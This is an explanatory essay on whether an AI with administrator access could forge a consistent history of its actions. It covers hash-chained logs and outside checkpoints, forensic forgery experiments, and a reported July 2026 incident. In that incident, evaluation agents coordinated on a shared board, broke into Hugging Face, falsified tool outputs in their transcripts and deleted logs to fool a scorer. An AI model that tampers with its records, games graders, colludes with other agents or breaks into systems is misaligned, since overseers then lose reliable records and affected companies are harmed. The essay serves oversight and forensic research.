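# Whether a capable AI with system access could forge a consistent history

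## What forging a consistent history would require

A log is a computer system's time-ordered record of events, such as who signed in, which program opened which file, and what data left the machine and when. After a break-in or an accident, investigators read the logs to work out what happened. But the logs are usually stored on the same machines the intruder has broken into. Someone who controls those machines could in principle rewrite the entries, redo the checks that protect them, and make up new entries to fill the gaps. How much could they forge before anyone noticed, and what could a verifier (the party that checks the account) still rely on?

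Computer security has dealt with versions of this question for decades. It has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks by running tools such as a command line or an email account. People reconstruct what an agent did largely from its transcript, which logs its reasoning, its tool calls and what those calls returned. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents behave as intended, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that it is increasingly important to be able to work out afterwards what happened in an incident. So far, agents have been bad at hiding what they did. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence, though Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in one of them, in July 2026, tried to tamper with logs.

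The records are often easy to reach. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four popular open-source agents, posing as an outsider who could message the agents but had no access to the machine. They could tamper with the log files of three.

### Rights, keys and fingerprints

Administrator rights (called root on Linux and similar systems) let their holder change any file, replace any program and read any program's memory. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) points out that an attacker with these rights can alter log files even if the system signs or encrypts them, because the attacker can read the keys from memory. In the extreme case, a full-system compromise, the intruder controls every program, key and stored record on the affected machines from some moment on.

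Three cryptographic tools do most of the work of protecting logs.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who changes a record can also compute the new record's hash.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a function that takes a secret key and a record and returns a short tag, always the same tag for the same key and record. The tags should look random to anyone without the key. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this security definition. The writer of the log and the verifier share the key, so either of them could produce a valid tag.

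Digital signatures use a private key to sign records and a public key to check them, so outsiders with only the public key can verify a signed record but not forge one.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), a framework for judging agent records, ranks log protection on four levels: none, append-only storage (which blocks deletions and reordering), chained hashes, and signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveys offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Stronger protection is worth adding, but an intruder who compromises the full system can defeat it. The intruder then controls the software that blocks deletions, can recompute every hash, and has the signing key if it is stored on the machine.

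Designers mostly aim for tamper-evident logs, which let a verifier detect changes but don't prevent them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop an untrusted machine from altering or destroying records it holds. They add that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it, regardless of its mathematical design.

### Altering, recomputing, inventing

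"Forging the logs" runs together three jobs of very different difficulty.

Altering records is the easy one. With administrator rights it is a matter of editing files.

Recomputing the checks on those records is mechanical, so skill doesn't help an intruder unless it can break the cryptography. Without such a break, the intruder needs both the keys and access to every copy of the old checks, or the forgery fails at the first comparison.

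Inventing plausible records is the part that depends on cleverness, and no key makes it easier. Deleting an hour of activity also removes that hour's routine events, so the forger has to replace them with records that agree with all other evidence of the same events.

Some evidence suggests that readers often miss a small, careful forgery. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the program that runs an agent and also writes its transcript. They copied 115 transcripts and changed one item in each copy, by removing something, rewriting it or adding something that never happened. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The runs lasted at most seven minutes,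 and the team had refined the changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy when it saw both side by side. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether somebody could rewrite the records of a month of a company's business.

Destroying a history is much easier than forging one. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which describes a log design for smart devices, acknowledges that an attacker who cannot produce a valid chain for old entries could still delete every log. Deletion hides what happened but tends to reveal that something did, whereas a forger wants the verifier to suspect nothing. This difference is less clear when the gap has an innocent explanation. Logs also disappear through botched migrations and full disks, so an investigator who treats every missing log as proof of guilt will sometimes be wrong.

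Whether an attacker can forge a log entry depends on when it was written. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz divide an attack into three phases: the system runs normally while the attacker probes it, then the attacker is inside without full control, then the attacker has full control. The system still logs accurately in the first two phases, and those entries may well contain traces of the break-in. They can be protected, for instance by destroying each key after use so that a stolen key cannot be used to forge older records (forward security). From the third phase on, the attacker can write anything and authenticate it with the machine's own keys. If an organisation gives an AI agent administrator rights on the day of installation, there may be no earlier period whose entries can be trusted.

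### A chain of three entries

A small example shows what chaining does. Write m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the texts of three log entries, and H for the hash function. Start from a fixed public value h₀ and compute

h₁ = H(h₀, 1, m₁), h₂ = H(h₁, 2, m₂), h₃ = H(h₂, 3, m₃).

Each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its text. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, builds its audit log in a similar way. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

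| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Rewritten text | Rewritten hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 agent starts backup | 7c1e | 09:00 agent starts backup | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05 agent sends customer file to outside address | a94f | 09:05 agent copies customer file to backup disk | 3b02 |
| 3 | 09:10 agent ends backup | e6d8 | 09:10 agent ends backup | 51c7 |

If someone edits only the text of entry 2, a verifier recomputes its hash, gets 3b02 where the log has a94f, and detects the edit. If the forger also replaces that hash, entry 3 fails because its hash depended on a94f. But a forger who controls the machine can recompute the remaining hashes, replacing e6d8 with 51c7, so that the whole chain verifies. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-driven genome design, acknowledges that when one administrator controls both its log and the verifier, the chain catches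 accidents and tampering by ordinary users but misses a rewrite by someone with privileged access.

Suppose someone outside the system keeps a note from 09:11 reading "three entries, e6d8". That note is a checkpoint, a hash that summarises the log up to some point and is held beyond the intruder's reach. The rewritten log ends in 51c7, which doesn't match. To get past the checkpoint, the forger would have to find a different history that hashes to e6d8, which is infeasible by the definition of a hash. The count matters too, because entry 1 alone is a valid chain, and without the count a verifier could not tell a log with its tail cut off from one that was always short.

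A one-line checkpoint held elsewhere can therefore reveal that the history was rewritten, which hashing on the machine alone cannot do. But a checkpoint taken at 09:01 covers only entry 1, so the other two can still be rewritten. The 09:11 checkpoint shows that the history changed, but not what entry 2 originally contained. If the agent never logged the 09:05 transfer, the checkpoint can't reveal the omission.

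### Unchanged is not the same as complete

A log has integrity if its records have not changed since the system wrote them, and it is complete if it includes everything that happened. Hashes, MACs and signatures are used to check integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example. A firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log, which passes verification and records three emails sent to outsiders with attachments. The mail gateway's separate log shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a path its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Verifying the chain again would not show which of these happened. With no checkpoint outside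 the firm, nobody can rule out that the chain was rewritten, either.

Logs can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for instance when it contains several tool calls at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set. The transcripts of those runs looked complete, and every line in them was true.

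The same researchers also made a harness falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

### Why content alone cannot settle the matter

If everything a verifier sees comes from the compromised system, an agent that misbehaved could leave exactly the same log as one that behaved and kept an accurate log. The verifier's procedure takes the log as input, so it gives the same answer in both cases, and either "all is well" or "something is wrong" would be false in one of them. A more sophisticated procedure or a longer hash would not change this. Zhao proves a version of this result as a lemma, which states that a rule that never gives a false verdict must answer "undecidable"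 whenever the same records fit both a world where the claim holds and a world where it fails.

The argument assumes that the intruder can produce the log an honest world would have produced, which may not hold. Zhao's model requires only omission, since the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any. Omission is easy, but a full forgery also requires invention, and real forgers make mistakes. Checking the log's content is therefore still useful. A contradiction is good evidence that something is wrong with the log, but the absence of contradictions is weak evidence of honesty, and weaker the more capable the suspected forger is.

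To do better, the verifier needs something the intruder lacks. This might be a secret that the system erased before the intruder arrived, or an outside record of an event, which the compromised system did not write and cannot reach. It might also be separate hardware. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) grants the adversary full control of the system and assumes only that the keys inside one security module stay secret. The verifier can also use a physical measurement, such as the power a machine draws, or rely on a limit to the intruder's time or computing power, so that a correct answer arrives too late if the machine has to fake it. Each of these options depends on an assumption about the world outside the log, and that assumption could be wrong.

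Dai and colleagues tested an outside record. Their sandbox kept a ledger of what passed between harness and model, in a place the harness did not write to. They compared the ledger with the transcript, looking for entries that appeared only in the ledger, which point to omissions, or only in the transcript, which point to fabrications. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean transcripts. This was far better than any reader managed, and it worked because the harness could not alter the ledger. An intruder who also controlled the sandbox could forge both records. Even then, the company that served the model would hold its own copy of the calls, which the researchers found matched the ledger byte for byte.

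### From one sandbox to several organisations

How much an intruder can forge depends on where their control stops. Four levels of access are worth keeping apart.

An agent confined to one sandbox, an environment with a restricted view of the machine around it, can at most rewrite what the sandbox contains. The host machine still has its own record of what went in and out.

Once an intruder controls a host, that host's own account of events is unreliable too. The remaining evidence is what other machines recorded, such as the mail gateway, the login server, the network equipment, and the log server if there is one. Copying logs to another machine helps only while that machine is uncompromised, and Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz object that it "just shifts the problem elsewhere". They are right that the log server can be compromised as well, but the intruder then has to compromise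 two machines instead of one.

If an AI controls a whole organisation, the organisation's internal records can no longer be used to check one another. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator runs an append-only log inside its own trust domain, the verifier still has to trust the operator. Independent evidence then has to come from customers, banks, suppliers and anyone else who kept records of their dealings with the organisation.

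An AI would need to control several organisations to reach those notes. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposed linking the tamper-evident histories of services that do not trust one another, so that each service holds evidence about the others.

Each step makes a consistent forgery harder because it adds independent records. In another of Zhao's examples, an authorisation server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs the sending at 10:02:14, and the gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15 with a fingerprint of the attachment that it computed itself. To erase that email, a forger would have to change all three records so that they still agree on recipient, file and order, and the recipient would still have a copy. The number of pairs a verifier can compare rises from three with three records to forty-five with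 ten. The forger also has to know that every record exists, because a single overlooked one beyond its reach is enough to expose the forgery.

Counting records can mislead, though. Ten logs that one administrator account can edit protect against forgery no better than one, and an organisation may not find out that a single account can edit them all until somebody has taken it over.

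## Experiments in which people forged digital evidence

Many people assume that digital evidence is easy to forge, because a changed bit looks no different from one that was always that way. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the usual view that someone can alter digital evidence "without leaving a perceptible trace" unless some mechanism exists to prevent or detect it. Since 2016, Felix Freiling's group at the Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany has tested this view by having some people forge evidence and others try to spot the forgeries. Real cases would be a poor substitute for these experiments because nobody would notice a good forgery in a real case, as group member Janine Schneider points out in Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, the transcript of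 a 2022 talk.

### A website visit that never happened

Freiling and Hösch (2018), in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, gave students on a forensics course a disk image (a complete copy of a disk) from a computer that had never visited a certain website. The students had to make it look as if someone had visited the site during a set period and downloaded pictures, and they could change any bit of the image with any tool. The researchers then mixed the forgeries with genuine images from machines that had visited the site, and gave each student one image to judge. The students knew they had an even chance of getting a forgery.

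Thirteen students produced forgeries, spending between 2 and 21 hours each and nearly 9 on average. Eleven students then each judged an image. They caught all six forgeries and recognised four of the five genuine images. One of the most thorough analysts mistook the fifth for a forgery after finding log entries which showed that the machine had stopped synchronising its clock. The researchers never worked out why the entries were there. In *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Forensic Focus' transcript of his conference talk on the study, Hösch warns that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain.

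Analysts needed just over 11 hours on average to identify a forgery, and about 6 and a half to recognise a genuine image. Each forgery still took longer to make than to detect. (The averages seem to contradict this only because the analysts received six of the thirteen forgeries, evidently the more laborious ones.)

In another round, each forger wrote a program that the researchers ran on the machine with administrator rights, so the forgers never handled the disk themselves. Six students finished this round and judged every image correctly, though only two of the images were forgeries. Freiling and Hösch conclude that a consistent forgery takes more effort when the forger has less control over the evidence.

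These samples are very small. Even if each of the six forgeries in the first round had a one-in-three chance of fooling its analyst, all six would fail about 9% of the time.

### A connection planted in memory

In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) moved the task to memory images, which are copies of a computer's working memory at one moment. In the scenario, police suspect a man of running an illegal drug shop on a server. They copy his laptop's memory just before a power cut makes its encrypted disk inaccessible, so the memory image is the only evidence. The students played a dishonest investigator, planting signs that the laptop had connected to the server and that someone had run administrative commands there.

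Twenty-three students with no experience in memory forensics spent between 5 and 38 hours forging memory images, with an average of about 15.5 hours, almost twice the average for disk forgeries. Twenty-two students then judged one image each. They correctly identified all twelve genuine images and eight of the ten forgeries. The forgeries they caught took them a little over six hours each on average.

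The makers of the two successful forgeries spent more time than the other forgers, but they may also have been lucky in which analysts examined their work. One analyst spent only an hour on the image and had skipped the forging exercise. The other was the only participant who had not taken the introductory forensics course.

It is unclear whether putting more effort into a forgery makes it harder to detect. On disks, forgeries that took longer to make also took longer to detect, but in memory, those that took longer to make were detected faster. Each trend is based on at most ten forgeries, and Schneider and colleagues say their results are not statistically significant.

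The researchers also ran the exercise as a competition at a forensics conference in Oslo in 2019, where fifteen teams had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 memory images. The paper analyses five of the teams, leaving out those that came late, left early, solved too few images or mostly guessed. The five caught 75 of 91 forgeries (82%) and recognised 84 of 92 genuine images (91%), though at least one of them still guessed towards the end. The median recorded time on the 16 missed forgeries was eight seconds, but the clock restarted whenever a team reopened an image, so some of those answers may have followed a longer look.

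The researchers compare their results with the earlier ones and conclude that memory images seem harder to forge than disks, but that a finished forgery of a memory image is more likely to fool an analyst.

### Removing evidence without leaving a hole

Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, reversed the task. The machine had visited the website, and students had to remove the evidence so that an analyst would notice neither the visit nor the removal. In the first attempt, analysts caught 20 of 31 forgeries, but students had understood the task in different ways, and the researchers had to change the background story midway. In a second attempt with clearer instructions, analysts caught 19 of 21.

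Fourteen teams at a 2021 conference did much worse on the same kind of images. They caught 34 of 54 forgeries and wrongly flagged 17 of 47 genuine images. As before, the teams worked under time pressure and sometimes guessed.

The researchers regard the removal experiments as failures. The rates are only rough, because a careless forgery could go to a student with no time to examine it and a careful one to the best analyst in the class. The table lists all seven experiments by year of publication.

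| Experiment | Analysts | Forgeries caught | Genuine images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit planted on disk, full control (2018) | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Visit planted on disk by a program (2018) | 6 students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Connection planted in memory (2020) | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Connection planted in memory (2020) | 5 conference teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
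| Visit removed from disk, first attempt (2022) | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Visit removed from disk, second attempt (2022) | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Visit removed from disk (2022) | 14 conference teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Real investigators would find it harder to act on such judgements than the table suggests, because about half the images in these experiments were forgeries and the analysts were looking for them. Suppose instead that 10 images in 1,000 are forgeries. Examiners who performed as well as the Oslo teams would flag about 8 of the forgeries and about 86 of the 990 genuine images, so more than nine in ten of their alarms would be false. Investigators would need to check any suspicion they formed from reading the evidence against something else.

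### Why one event is hard to fake

A single visit to a website leaves traces in the browser's history, its stored copies of pages, the downloaded files and the disk's records of when those files changed. A forger has to know about all of these traces and make them agree. Many are metadata, meaning data about other data, such as timestamps and reference numbers. In their 2022 paper, Schneider and colleagues suggest that a perfect forgery may be impossible once a task involves metadata, because each correction can cause another inconsistency that needs correcting. Of the two best teams at the 2021 conference, one thought a perfect forgery was impossible and the other thought it depended on how much effort the forger put in.

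*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) examines the difficulties forgers face. Ten master's students had two weeks and administrator rights on a Windows computer. Its fictional owner had received an email explaining that a certain word referred to illegal material, and had then searched for that word and downloaded pictures. The students had to make the download appear to predate the email, as if he hadn't known what the word meant. They had to work on the running machine, so their tampering left its own traces.

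The study calls contradictions within the doctored records first-order traces. Second-order traces are signs of the tampering itself, such as evidence that someone used an editing tool. Removing those leaves further traces, and so on. The student who went furthest in removing them described a "chain of issues" that got harder with every round. Another student didn't try to remove them, expecting that the work "would continue indefinitely".

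The students behaved as if they had a fixed "tampering budget" of time and knowledge. They started with the most obvious records, and only a few reached those deeper in the system. Some made plain mistakes, such as giving every event the same time. Three decided not to touch the email, partly because the mail server might hold a true copy that they could not change.

Nobody judged these forgeries afterwards, so the study gives no detection rate. It concludes that perfect forgeries may be almost impossible and that even state forgers leave traces, citing a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart. That case is weak evidence about forgers in general, because tampering leads to a dispute only if somebody notices it.

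A rough calculation shows how the traces add up. Suppose an event leaves n traces, the forger gets each one right with probability p, and the examiner checks each one with probability q and recognises any error. If these chances are independent, the forgery escapes notice with probability

(1 − q(1 − p))ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a forger with a 95% chance of getting each trace right has a 36% chance of fooling an examiner who checks all 20 traces. If the examiner checked only half of them, that chance would rise to 60%. A forger with a 99% chance on each trace would succeed 82% of the time when all 20 are checked, but only 37% of the time when 100 are checked.

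The chances of fixing each trace are not really independent, because a forger who has never heard of some kind of record will miss every trace of that kind. If the forger cannot reach a trace that contradicts the forgery, such as the mail server's copy, then p, the chance of fixing that trace, is zero. However well the forger handles everything else, the forgery then succeeds with probability at most 1 − q, where q is the chance that the examiner checks that trace.

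Traces also differ in how hard they are to change. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) proposes scoring sources of evidence for tamper resistance, so that investigators can consider it when they reconstruct events.

### Destroying evidence is easier

Anti-forensics means deliberately trying to obstruct a forensic investigation. The usual categories are hiding data, wiping it, obscuring the trail to mislead investigators, and attacking their tools or procedures. Hiding includes using rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's activity on a machine.

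In *SoK*, a review of 123 papers on the subject, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) stress that whether an act counts as anti-forensics depends on intent. A hacker who deletes log files is practising anti-forensics, but a cloud provider that deletes old data to save money is not, even though it makes investigations harder.

Of the 123 papers in the review, 42 covered falsifying or manipulating data, the most common subject. Hiding data was covered in 29, attacks on tools or methods in 25, wiping in 19 and obscuring the trail in 14, with some papers counted under several headings. Most of the papers propose or test countermeasures, but according to the review, it is still unclear whether these keep up with the known attacks.

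Wiping records takes less knowledge than falsifying them, since it doesn't require writing anything that fits the other records. Even a crude wipe can seriously hinder an investigation. In the 2018 experiment, one student deleted log files, among other sabotage. The tampering was obvious, but the analyst who received that student's image spent more time on it than any analyst spent on any other image, because it was so hard to prove what had happened.

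The removal experiments were closer to forgery than plain deletion would be, because the researchers ruled out wiping the disk or emptying the whole browser history, which an analyst would notice at once. Two students in the 2025 study considered deleting the Windows event logs, but decided it would look too suspicious and left them as they were. According to Forensic Focus's record of her talk, however, Schneider said that people in the real world would probably just try to delete everything, and she mentioned two American defendants who tried to delete evidence and did it badly.

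### Would an AI forger do better?

The forgers in all these experiments were students, and most were taking other courses at the same time, so the detection rates are a poor guide to what a capable AI could do.

An AI would probably be less limited by time and knowledge than the people in these experiments. In the 2025 study, the less experienced students mostly caught up with their better-informed classmates while preparing, by reading, experimenting and asking the AI tools available in 2023. A capable model would start with much of what they learned. It could also check its work more patiently, since few of the students checked theirs as an investigator would.

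Plausible histories may also become easier to write. Plankl, Göbel and Baier (2026), in *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI*, propose using language models to write scenarios for synthetic forensic datasets, because researchers have too few real datasets. Their purpose is legitimate, but forgers also need believable scenarios.

Skill helps less with the problem of control. An AI agent with administrator rights normally works on a running machine, as the students did in 2025, so its own activity adds to the traces it would have to hide. A more capable model might hide those traces better, but like the students, it could not change a copy on a mail server it cannot reach.

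Detection may also come to take less work. Students spent an average of 6 to 11 hours on each disk image, presumably much of it looking for contradictions, and software could do that across every record on the disk. In the calculation above, a forger with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 traces right escapes notice 74% of the time if the examiner checks 30 of them, but only 37% of the time if the examiner checks them all. More checking would also turn up more innocent oddities, like the clock entries that misled the student in 2018, so the extra checking is useful only if the examiner can distinguish these from signs of forgery.

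There is little published evidence on how good AI examiners are. Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose language models had significant limitations in generating solutions to forensic tasks, but models have improved a lot since then. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* notes that the field lacked a standard way to measure the models' performance and proposes one for reconstructing timelines. The review by Schneider and colleagues, whose literature search ended in July 2024, found no anti-forensics papers on investigating AI systems or on using AI in investigations. AI examiners also have their own weakness, which is that written instructions in the evidence can steer their judgement. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) set out to measure this weakness.

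Whether an AI agent's forgery is detected may depend more on the kind of record than on the agent's skill. Students caught 16 of the 18 forgeries in which someone had planted evidence on a disk or in memory. Human readers were far worse at detecting altered agent transcripts in the study by Dai and colleagues, where the changes were small and the readers had little else to check them against. An agent that only has to falsify its own transcript has far fewer records to keep consistent than someone forging evidence on a disk.

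## What AI agents did to their own records in 2026

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI tried to falsify their own transcripts, and about a hundred of them succeeded on a small scale. OpenAI, an outside team, and the company the agents had attacked each investigated.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. Each agent got a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared service that supplied software packages.

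According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to find out how the benchmark scored them. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

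According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, gained full control of at least one production machine, and copied four private code repositories. For a few days they had administrator rights over parts of the infrastructure that Hugging Face later had to investigate.

### Why the agents wanted to change their transcripts

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents on the board had found a shortcut to the flags. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves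 "poisoned" and wanted that part of the transcript deleted.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about manipulating their transcripts always did so to trick the scorer, a grading program, and showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade people. The clearest of these signs were the bland, false descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

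That limits what we can learn from the incident about forging a whole history. An agent needs only one convincing scene of capturing the flag properly to satisfy a grader, but to satisfy human investigators it would also have to alter or erase the evidence on the message board, in the network records and on Hugging Face's servers. There is little sign that any agent tried. The agents even neglected their own reasoning, the most incriminating part of their transcripts, and seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on the models' reasoning may have taught them not to worry about it.

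In at least 20% of the approximately 1,300 transcripts METR had, the agent expressed clear interest in tampering with its transcript. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. These percentages describe a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it chose most of these transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, where an agent would meet others already working on the problem and handing out assignments.

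METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did during the incident. One agent that considered removing the record of having seen its flag did ask itself whether that was ethical, and noted that someone could probably detect the edit. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none in which one tried.

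The test conditions probably made all this more likely, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That result covers only break-ins, and the tendency to tamper with records might not fall as far.

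### What they managed to falsify

Agents on the board worked on falsifying both the commands and the outputs recorded in their transcripts. By the end of July 9, at least 30 had inserted something false into the recorded output of a command. By July 11, agents could also make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least a dozen agents contributed to this work, and nearly a hundred tried out the results.

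METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsified calls it found were small tests and easy to spot. In one transcript, an agent ran a harmless command that should have printed the word REAL, but the recorded output was SPOOFTEST. METR also looked for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, and found none.

An agent had to prepare its falsifications, and the preparations showed up in its transcript, so a careful reader could tell where the record stopped being reliable. Experimenting with falsification was also risky for the agents, and several seem to have crashed their own runs or lost the ability to run commands.

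The count of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search behind it missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. The search would also miss any forgery good enough to remove all signs of itself. METR doubts there were any, because a perfect forgery would be a big step from these crude tests and METR would expect to have seen something in between. This argument seems fairly strong here, since the agents shared their techniques and would probably have announced a breakthrough on the board. METR saw no such announcement, though it did not search thoroughly for one. The argument would be weaker for a single agent that kept its methods to itself.

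Agents had less success changing entries already in the transcript. They often edited or deleted log files they could reach inside their own containers (the closed-off environments they worked in). But OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so this did not affect the copies investigators later read. Most of the agents that tried it seem to have understood that. One deleted some files anyway, reasoning: "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

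METR's investigation, which covered the period up to July 13, found no case in which an agent had changed earlier entries in a real transcript. As far as the reports show, this was because the transcripts were stored somewhere the agents had not reached, not because a hash chain or signature protected them.

### Two accounts of the same logs

OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR reports that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that OpenAI would have used transcripts like these if it had run a scorer that reads transcripts.

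The two accounts seem compatible only if they refer to different things. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log that the falsifications did not change. Or OpenAI may have been describing different attempts, since that part of its report covers training as well as the July evaluations. METR did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking the company's claims was outside the scope of METR's work.

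Both statements could also be true. The falsifications did not let an agent see any output that was missing from its transcript. So the transcript could accurately record what the model received, even though what it received was a false account of what the machine had done. In that case, nobody altered the log, but it was still misleading. Dai and colleagues had deliberately produced much the same situation with their falsifying harness.

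METR's account is more useful than OpenAI's for judging how far transcripts can be trusted, because it gives a count and describes particular cases. OpenAI's sentence would be reassuring only if "the logs" included an independent record of what the machines actually ran.

### How the investigators recovered the truth

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its automated monitoring flagged a suspicious combination of signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company could not name the model behind them. It had first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained so many attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines.

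Much of this evidence came from a sandbox that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal. The agents had broken into it and used it as a base for the attack. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company deciphered most of the encrypted material and matched the agents' actions to its own platform logs.

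Most of those actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports. An attack by trial and error leaves a forger many more events to account for than one that goes straight to its target. The breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of the actions on July 11 alone and lists "cleanup" among the last day's activities.

This reconstruction relied on logs from a sandbox where the agents had administrator rights. They could presumably have deleted or rewritten those logs, which would have left Hugging Face with much less evidence. Matching the logs against its own records gave some protection, although the agents had also taken over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The reconstruction therefore worked partly because the agents hadn't set out to prevent it.

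OpenAI came to the same events from the other end. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual activity in its research systems, and nobody yet connected the two. The connection came on July 20:

- OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in.
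- Hugging Face had come across the hostname of OpenAI's package service in its investigation.
- Hugging Face had also come across the same outside storage account.

To prevent this, the agents would have had to clean up the records of two companies and an account at a third, and to know which details the companies might compare. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

Throughout this time, OpenAI had the transcripts in which agents openly discussed the attack. On June 27, well before the attack began, a security alert had led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the monitoring of models' reasoning that it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Crosby and Wallach point out that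 a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it, and a log that nobody has tampered with also needs auditing to reveal an attack.

The table lists the main records of the incident and how exposed each one was.

| Record | Where it was | How far the agents could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Log files in an agent's container | OpenAI's test environment | Agents often edited or deleted them, but investigators used other records |
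| Transcripts | OpenAI | Agents put false tool outputs into at least 96, with no later edits found by July 13 |
| Message board | OpenAI's package service | Investigators saw only failed attempts to change messages, but agents had administrator rights before OpenAI copied the board |
| Logs on the outside sandbox | A Modal customer's rented machine | Agents had administrator rights, but some logs survived |
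| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Agents controlled some of the surrounding infrastructure |

The agents had some access to each of these records or to the systems around it, but nobody has reported an agent trying to make all the records agree.

Even honest accounts of the incident differ in places. METR writes that on July 10 an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. OpenAI puts the number at 14. Both had access to the transcripts, and neither had an obvious reason to misreport the number.

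### What the investigators could have missed

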